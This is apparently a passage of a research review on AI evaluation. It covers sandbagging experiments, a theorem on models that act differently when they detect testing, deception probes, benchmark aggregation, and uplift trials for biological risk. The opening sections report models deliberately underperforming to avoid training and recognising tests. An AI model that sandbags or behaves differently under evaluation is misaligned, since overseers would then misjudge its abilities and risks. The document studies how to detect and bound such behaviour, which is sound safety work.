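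When the instructions also gave a reason and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. These results show that models can underperform on request, but they don't measure how often models would do so without being asked.

In another experiment by Jang and colleagues, 12 models could discover facts about their training by reading files. An AI judge found deliberate underperformance aimed at avoiding training updates in 23.3% of 240 runs when the files contained full information, and in 17.9% when they contained the least. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that current models do not do this spontaneously. However, the researchers had planted the files, and rates differed between models.

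*Propensities Please* (2026) uses another method to study sandbagging without a password. It fine-tunes the language model Kimi K2.6 on synthetic documents, then places it in a scenario that gives it a reason to fail. A model that answers more than ten data-analysis questions correctly must undergo training to remove its ability to sabotage research, and this training would significantly impair it. The model learns that it has already answered ten correctly. The experiment tests whether the model is willing to sandbag when it believes that oversight works, but does not establish that it has sandbagged on any actual evaluation. The paper also points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means scoring below one's capability, which may be unknown.

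Psychologists who test for faked memory loss have a partial answer to that difficulty. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing will score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores much worse must know enough to avoid the right answers. With four options and 100 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this sign in small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time when told to underperform. Testers could look for a preference for certain positions even when the score seems plausible. But neither sign would be likely to catch a model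 like Cedar, which scored as a genuinely weaker model would.

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the evidence that leading models can. Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised the BrowseComp benchmark, but used that knowledge to raise its score. Jang and colleagues found that many models reasoned about their training but did not then underperform, so a remark such as "this looks like a test" in a transcript is weak evidence of sandbagging. Such a remark is still a reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

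### The indistinguishability theorem

A result from February 2026 states precisely what testing can't show about a model that responds to the test itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the problem "normative indistinguishability". The theorem concerns alignment, meaning whether a model follows the intended rules in every situation, and makes three assumptions:

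- The test regime can produce only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
- Two models exist that behave identically in every interaction the regime can produce, but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no amount of data from that regime can distinguish the two models. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of each message from the tester and each reply from the model. The tester follows the same procedure for both models, and the models reply in the same way, so each transcript has the same probability under both. Any score calculated from the transcripts therefore has the same distribution for both models.

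The third assumption almost contains the conclusion, so what matters in practice is how easily pairs of models arise that perform alike in testing but differently in deployment, and how large that difference can be. In a simulation, one agent always avoided lava, while another took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half the deployment layouts did. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48%.

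Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that gave one harmless label when its instructions signalled a test and another when they signalled deployment. It followed this rule every time on new prompts if the signal was worded as in training. When the signal was paraphrased, it gave the correct label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It chose the "test" label in 32% of the test settings and 35% of the deployment settings, so its labels no longer distinguished the two. Varying the wording of a test can therefore disrupt a simple rule like this one, although a more capable model might still detect a paraphrased signal.

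The paper also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment:

V ≤ √(2I)

*V* is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome between testing and deployment. *I* is the information, measured in natural units, that the model's input carries about which of the two settings the model is in, if both are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the input contains one clue, and the best guess from it is right 55% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.005 and *V* is at most 10 percentage points, so a model that succeeds in 4% of test runs could succeed in at most 14% of comparable runs in deployment. If the best guess is right 75% of the time, the limit on *V* is about 51 points. If it is always right, the formula gives no useful limit.

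This could give a safety case an upper bound, but the developer would have to know how well the best possible guesser could tell a test from real use. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested isn't enough, because it may detect more than its answers reveal. A long agent task also offers many more clues than a single question. The bound covers only the change caused by the setting, so it does not account for an attacker with better tools or prompts than the testers had.

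The theorem also applies to capability if one model has a dangerous skill that it never shows in the test regime and another model lacks the skill. Capability is still easier to investigate than alignment, because one repeatable success is enough to prove that a skill exists, but testers can't prove alignment from any single instance of good behaviour. Training can also test for capability, because if a few training steps bring out a complex skill, the model probably had most of it already. By contrast, training a model to behave well reveals little about how it would have behaved otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out evidence of a skill from training, because that evidence comes from a modified model and not from more answers by the original one.

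Records of how a developer trained a model are also evidence, but they can mislead. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both and found that the two models performed about equally well. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

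Evidence from inside the model looks more promising. In AISI's game, the blue team trained probes to detect deception. These are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, although its transcripts had revealed nothing. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. To calibrate a probe, testers need examples on which they know the model is not holding back, and they can't be sure they have any if they don't yet trust the model.

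## Can many benchmark scores be combined into one capability estimate?

Combining dozens of tests into one capability estimate reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, such as leaked answers or a bad scorer. It also widens the range of ability the estimate can cover, because easy tests reveal differences among weak models and hard tests reveal differences among strong ones. The usual tool is a latent-variable model, a statistical model that explains many observed scores through a few unobserved abilities. The simplest version assumes a single ability.

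### One ability on an arbitrary scale

Item response theory is a latent-variable method from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

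expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(A − D)))

Here *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

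The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through α(A − D). Adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

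For the same reason, no value on the scale marks where models become dangerous. "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves", according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, although differences between models are meaningful. To set a danger threshold, a developer would have to link the index to results on some dangerous task. Ho and colleagues linked it to METR's time horizons and found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But such a link relies on additional evidence from another test, and applying it to any model stronger than those used to fit it requires extrapolation.

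A fixed threshold would also be unstable, because Epoch AI fits all the models together and one model's value can shift when new results for other models are added. People also can't apply a threshold from one index to another. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, built mostly on its own benchmarks, and the scores from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the web page *Epoch AI*.

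Assuming that models have a single underlying ability is a more serious problem for dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their statistical model predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field. For example, a model trained mainly on virology could be dangerous and still have an unremarkable index.

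### Several abilities, and many ways to define them

A factor model predicts each score from a weighted sum of several abilities, called factors. The weights are called loadings. This describes AI models with uneven abilities better, but it creates a new ambiguity.

Suppose one benchmark measures only science skill, another measures only skill at long computer tasks, and a model scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second. We could also describe the model as having a general ability of 2, the average of the two scores, and a tilt towards science of 1, half their difference. Its science score is then 2 + 1 = 3 and its computer-task score is 2 − 1 = 1. The same conversion works for every model, so both descriptions fit any set of scores equally well. Statisticians call such a change of axes a rotation, though this one also changes the units. Researchers have to choose between the descriptions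 on other grounds, such as a preference for factors that each affect only a few benchmarks.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four skills to the scores of AI models and of human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. The loadings had to be positive, which rules out a tilt like the one above, but repeated runs still converged on two different sets of skills. They converged on the same set only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill and that successive releases of a model tend to improve.

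Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six while fitting the scores equally well. In the six, the leading models of August 2026 were about level with a skilled generalist at agent tasks and on course to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the four, the same models were about to pass every human group. So if a policy set its threshold at the level of an expert committee, the same data would support two quite different dates for reaching it.

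### Do tests of different abilities measure different things?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. Psychologists have checked it in two ways since the 1950s. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree closely, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less closely. For example, two hacking tests should rank models in much the same order, and a law exam should rank them less similarly.

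Both checks require some idea of how the abilities should be related. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write this down before they build a benchmark. The resulting nomological network maps how an ability is expected to relate to the narrow tasks that depend on it and to neighbouring abilities. Freiesleben suggests starting from theories of human cognition, but concedes that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model.

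*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the two checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, set aside eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

Capability benchmarks did well on the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Many safety benchmarks failed the first check, and some pairs that supposedly measured the same thing ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't go together. But accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than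 with other bias benchmarks. The right answer to some BBQ questions is "not answerable", and a model can miss it because of poor reasoning or bias.

Whether two benchmarks used the same scoring format predicted similar rankings better than whether they covered the same concept, and the effect was strongest for free-text answers graded by an AI judge. If a model gets low marks from an AI judge on two biology tests, a safety case shouldn't count the two results as independent evidence.

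Capability benchmarks agree so closely partly because larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors found by ordinary factor models mostly reflect the language model's size. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On data from a large public leaderboard, it fitted better than an ordinary factor model after accounting for complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from a model's size).

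Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance in Kearns's data, and that removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. These correlations describe the models that developers happened to build. If every bigger model has been better at both chemistry and programming, the two skills will correlate even if a developer could easily train one without the other.

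Zhu then looked at newer models in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or agent tasks. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure something distinct.

The structural test was whether the four economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not under the rule fixed in advance, which retained only one factor. The predictive test was how well each benchmark's scores could be predicted from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, though it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Using three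 factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra structure wasn't specifically economic.

The two tests disagree partly because they use different standards. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to reach a strength of 1.57 to count, and the observed value was 0.91. A second factor below that threshold could still exist and help prediction. Failing to find a separate factor for a dangerous skill would therefore be poor evidence that the skill always rises and falls with general ability.

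The prediction errors were also too large for a safety argument. When Zhu predicted an economic score from the average of the other benchmarks, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose a dangerous-capability test were equally predictable, with normally distributed errors. A model predicted to score half a standard deviation below the test's threshold would still have about a 15% chance of being over it.

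### Do dangerous-domain tests add information?

In 2024, *Safetywashing* by Ren and colleagues reported that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could present gains in general capability as progress in safety. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

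Tests of dangerous knowledge should overlap somewhat with tests of general knowledge, because someone who knows a lot of biology also knows more of the biology that matters for weapons. In the four-skill version of the index, the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell on the same axis as general science questions and advanced mathematics. Only 304 of the 3,773 biology and chemistry questions in *FUSE* concern specific hazards. Its twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on those 304 as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The top model changed, but the gap was smaller than the standard error.

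These results suggest that multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge add little to a general science score for ranking existing models. But the results provide little assurance about the next model. Extra biology training raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests, and an attacker could do the same to any model with published weights, perhaps without raising its general index. A general index is useful for deciding which models to test first for dangerous capabilities, but models with a low index still need to be tested.

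### Which skill is missing?

A different approach starts from what each task demands. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may forget which wall to go to, or may be unable to get there. If it succeeds at other tasks that need memory and navigation, the first explanation is the most likely.

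Burden and colleagues use a method called a measurement layout. The researcher lists the demands of each task and writes a formula for how success depends on those demands and the agent's abilities. Bayesian inference then estimates the abilities from the agent's successes and failures. They applied the method to 68 programs from a competition, using 69 tasks in a simulated arena, and estimated each program's eyesight and navigation ability.

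They multiplied the two abilities, since good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward. An agent with a 90% chance of navigating correctly and a 20% chance of seeing the reward succeeds 18% of the time, while averaging the two would give 55%. Many dangerous tasks also require every step to succeed, so an average can badly overstate what a model with one missing skill can do.

The layout also ties its scale to the tasks. Navigation ability ran from 0 to 5.3 because the tasks placed rewards at distances in that range. An agent's profile doesn't depend on which other agents were tested, whereas the Epoch index requires results from many models. However, the researcher has to know which skills each task demands and how they combine, which is manageable for a simulated arena but much harder for an attack on a company's network.

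A small invented example shows how the choice of tasks affects the answer. An attack needs two skills, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it. Testers set three tasks, and a model succeeds if and only if it has every skill that the task needs:

| Skills the model has | Task 1: find a flaw | Task 2: find and exploit a flaw in a web server | Task 3: find and exploit a flaw in a mail server |
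|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Finding only | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Exploiting only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first and third rows have the same results, but the difference between the two models matters because one that can only write exploits would still help an attacker who picks a known flaw from a public list. Adding more tasks like the second and third would never distinguish these models. If the testers replace the third task with writing an exploit for a flaw that they point out, the exploiting-only model succeeds and the model with neither skill fails, so all four patterns differ.

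Lin and Xu (2026) study rules of this kind in *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*. They note that practical tests rarely include a single-skill task for every skill. Their theorems address the related problem of working out which skills each task needs from many test-takers' results, and show that solving it doesn't always require single-skill tasks. In the example, however, testers need a task that requires only exploiting to tell "neither" from "exploiting only".

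Lin and Xu also allow for slips and lucky guesses. Suppose a model with the skills a task requires fails it 20% of the time, a model without them succeeds 10% of the time, errors are independent, and all four combinations of the two skills are equally likely beforehand. If the model then finds a flaw, exploits one it is shown, and fails the task that combines the two, there is a 46% chance that it has both skills, a 26% chance that it has only the first, a 26% chance that it has only the second, and a 3% chance that it has neither. If the errors really were random, repeating the tasks would soon show which skills the model has.

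It may not be possible to combine many benchmark scores into one capability estimate. Suppose two tasks each test one skill and a third task requires both. If a model always passes the first two and always fails the third, it may lack some other skill, such as planning, or it may refuse any request that looks like a complete attack. The three scores fit both explanations equally well, so testers need other evidence, such as results from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse.

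### Reporting a profile

*FUSE* reports separate scores for knowledge, defence and harm and does not add them up. The knowledge score comes from an item response model, while the defence and harm scores come from an AI judge's marks out of 100. *FUSE* also splits the harm score into how often the model fails to comply and how severe its answers are when it does comply.

Combining even two measures, such as compliance rate and severity, loses information. Suppose one model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its answers have a severity of 80, while another complies with 50% and its answers have a severity of 8. The product is 4 for both. But the first model is much more dangerous if a user can get past its refusals, and an inability argument assumes that some user can.

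*FUSE* tested twelve commercial models and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.56 among their scores for knowledge, defence and severity. With so few models, the largest correlation has a rough 95% interval of about 0 to 0.86, so the data alone don't establish how separate the three are. A stronger reason for reporting them separately is that they mean different things. An attacker can sometimes remove a model's refusals, but can't supply missing knowledge in the same way.

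A profile doesn't supply a danger threshold either. Zero on the knowledge score is the average of the twelve models, so a score measures a model relative to that group. The judge ranked the models' answers in roughly the same order as three human experts, but its marks were 18 to 24 points higher on average, so *FUSE* uses the marks only to rank models.

### Arguing from a more capable model

A ranking can be enough for a safety case if an earlier model was acceptable. If that model was below a capability threshold and a new one is less capable at everything relevant, the new model is below the threshold too. The ranking doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point or unit, and it doesn't change if an error lowers both models' scores by the same proportion.

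Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 argues in this way about the automation of AI research. The company had already concluded that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, was below its threshold. It had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Sonnet 5 then did worse than Mythos 5 on all five automated research tasks in the card:

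| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation (speed-up) | 372× | 285× | 431× |
| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.80 | 4.51 |
| Language model training (speed-up) | 51× | 26× | 70× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 24.7 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| Novel compiler (complex tests passed) | 70.4% | 76.1% | 85.3% |

Anthropic concludes that the analysis for Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". This requires, first, that the tests drew out a similar share of each model's ability. On the compiler task, if they drew out 95% of what Mythos 5 could do but only 80% of what Sonnet 5 could do, Mythos 5's true success rate would be about 90% and Sonnet 5's about 95%, reversing their order. The order holds as long as the share for Sonnet 5 was at least 0.89 times the share for Mythos 5. Nothing in the table suggests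 a gap that large, but Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour.

The tests must also cover the skills that matter. Recent models had already passed the highest marks, which correspond to as much as 40 hours of human work, on every task in Anthropic's suite except the compiler. The tasks therefore no longer determined whether a model was below the threshold. That depended on the pace of research and on whether the model could replace senior staff, and Anthropic did not repeat its staff survey for Sonnet 5. The argument assumes that a model worse at these tasks is also worse at the kinds of research work they leave out. This is reasonable given the large margins on most of the tasks, but the scores don't test it.

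The comparison fails if the new model is better at even one skill that could make it cross the threshold. With Opus 4.7 as the reference, Sonnet 5 would have scored lower on four tasks but higher on the compiler task. The biology results were also uneven. In one test, models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. When they had to rely on their own knowledge, Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models in the comparison, but not Mythos 5.

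For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic nevertheless carried over its conclusion about Opus 4.8 because it judged Sonnet 5's capabilities broadly comparable. The virus test measures only an early step, so one higher score on it is no cause for alarm. But showing that a new model is comparable to an earlier one supports a weaker safety argument than showing that it is less capable. If each of ten successive models is slightly better than the last, and developers call each one comparable to its predecessor, the tenth could be well above a threshold that the first was below.

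Cost can also reverse the order of two models. Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus models, so an attacker with a fixed budget can try a Sonnet model more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weaker model succeeds in 10% of attempts at $1 each and a stronger one in 20% of attempts at $5 each. If attempts are independent, an attacker with $50 has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once with the weaker model and an 89% chance with the stronger one. The comparison therefore has to fix the attacker's budget rather than the number of attempts.

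Because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on it. Anthropic did no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, so any estimate of how much Sonnet 5 would help a person build a weapon has to come from the model's scores and from studies of other models.

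## What do trials with human participants add?

Trials with human participants directly measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people. A high benchmark score doesn't show this, because a user may fail to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer, or put a right one into practice. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to use the model or to join a control group that works without it.

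### What randomisation identifies

Let Y₁ be 1 if a participant would succeed with access to the model and 0 otherwise. Let Y₀ be the same for the alternative, usually the internet alone. Then

average uplift = average of Y₁ − average of Y₀

Researchers can't observe how the same beginner would do both with and without the model, because someone who has done the task once is no longer a beginner. They therefore compare two groups. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled might pick the model, and the comparison would mix their skill with the model's help. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else. With unlimited participants, the difference between the groups' success rates would equal the average uplift.

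But it identifies only the average effect of offering these participants this model, on this task, against this alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and because research communities use it for different questions. Changing only the alternative can change the measured effect. Anthropic measures biological risk against what people could do with the tools of 2023, while other developers compare their model with a competitor's.

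Randomisation also doesn't make the trial resemble the threat. If the participants are students with eight weeks and the feared attacker is a trained biologist with a year, recruiting a thousand more students gives a more precise average for students but doesn't make them any more like the biologist.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

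Of 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so access to a model might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

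The interval is so wide because almost all participants failed. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

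The result is more informative about the absolute difference than about the ratio. Newcombe's method gives an interval for the effect of access that runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. In a companion survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. That 15-point gain is well outside the interval, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain as large as the forecasters expected, but poor evidence on whether models doubled a small chance of success.

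After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and participants. They estimated that access made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

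These estimates suggest a modest benefit, and the fitted model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect on a typical task is positive. The intervals include no effect and some harm to performance, so the estimates do not demonstrate uplift. But the intervals also include a chance of success two and a half times as high, which would be a substantial uplift for an attacker. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

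Participants with models were also ahead on partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference. But attendance came after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

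Even exact completion rates would not show how many people the models helped. If the true rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, the models might have helped nobody and caused 1.4% of participants to fail. They might also have helped 5.2% who would otherwise have failed, and caused all of the 6.6% who would otherwise have succeeded to fail. These rates would identify the average effect, but would only place the share of people helped between 0% and 5.2%.

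### Experts writing plans

In Anthropic's virology trials, people with PhD-level expertise write out a complete procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group has the model, and the control group has only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which gives each procedure a score between 0 and 1 and counts up to 18 critical failures.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance. An average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 give these results for the groups with models:

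| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |

The lower score for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it was less helpful than Opus 4.5, because the group using it had one less day. The two cards also report slightly different results for Opus 4.5, with the later one giving it a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures.

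Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 was just below the first threshold of 2. The ratio implies that the control group scored about 0.34, so the model group would have reached the threshold with an average only 0.01 higher. Differences between a few participants could easily account for that much. Scores also can't exceed 1, so no model can more than double a control group's score of 0.5 or higher. Giving both groups more time may therefore hide uplift by raising the control group's score.

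For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the second threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. After consulting experts, it argued that the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. But a later model whose users averaged three failures would have been a concern under the old threshold and would pass under the new one.

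An average is also an odd measure of this danger. Anthropic notes that even one critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable. If nine participants write plans with seven failures each and a tenth writes a plan with none, the average is 6.3, which passes both thresholds comfortably even though one person has a workable plan.

Anthropic's creative-biology trial used a threshold that partly avoids this. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, again with a model or with only the internet. Several experts marked the reports independently. The preregistered threshold required a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The group with models scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely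 to succeed. The trial thus found that Opus 4.6 helped, and Anthropic relied partly on it to conclude that the model was below its next biological threshold.

### A written plan and work at the bench

Models have so far helped people much more with text than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as those with the internet alone. Even the upper limit in the laboratory trial was only 2.62.

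Using a written plan as the endpoint is cheap, takes days instead of months, and lets experts mark the result without anyone handling a dangerous organism. But nobody carries out the plan, so graders have to judge whether it would work. Anthropic itself warns that writing protocols "may correlate poorly to real-world execution". A person may be unable to carry out a good plan, or may notice the problem in a flawed one and fix it with the model's help.

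Tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained from laboratory work, could explain the gap. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they went through the trial's transcripts and notebooks in November 2026. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work, and models often gave them wrong advice.

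The original analysis credited 56 participants in the model group with requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and the 12 who succeeded are 41% of that group. This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, though it doesn't prove that better advice would have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, since those who chose correctly may also have been more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

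The newest trial result is again text-based. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), 20 participants planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival company's model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one unusual participant strongly affected the averages. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. A comparison between two models can't establish this, because the groups would also score alike if both models helped a great deal. The conclusion has to rest on how poor the plans were in absolute terms, or on a comparison with a group that had no model. The trial does address how much Beam adds to what people can already get, a narrower question that matters for release.

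### Which way the estimates err

In this table, "too low" and "too high" describe an estimate relative to the uplift that a determined attacker would get from the best current model.

| Feature of the trial | Likely effect on estimated uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants barely use the model | Too low |
| Controls secretly use AI | Too low |
| Participants use the model badly | Usually too low |
| The model refuses, but an attacker could remove refusals | Too low |
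| The trial removes refusals, but the attacker couldn't | Too high |
| Controls may not ask other people for help | Too high |
| Rare skilled people gain more than the average | Too low for them |
| Newer and better models have appeared | Too low |
| The sample is small | Imprecise, in either direction |

The first two problems have a simple arithmetic. If access matters only through use, and use helps everyone equally, then

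observed uplift = (share using AI in the model group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of use

If 80% of the model group and 5% of the controls use AI, and using it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the expected difference between the groups is 7.5 points. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Use in the model group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person.

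Participants' lack of skill in using the models is harder to correct for. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. The novices in the computer-based study scored lower than the models did alone. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. That inference is weak because the confidence interval was wide and people who are struggling may ask for more help.

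Poor skill at using the internet has the opposite effect, inflating the measured uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice's best strategy succeeds 30% of the time with the internet and 50% with a model, an uplift of 20 points. If participants reach only 10% with the internet and 40% with the model, the trial measures an uplift of 30 points. The difference between the groups is therefore not a lower bound on uplift, even though the model group's success rate is a lower bound on what such people could achieve with the model.

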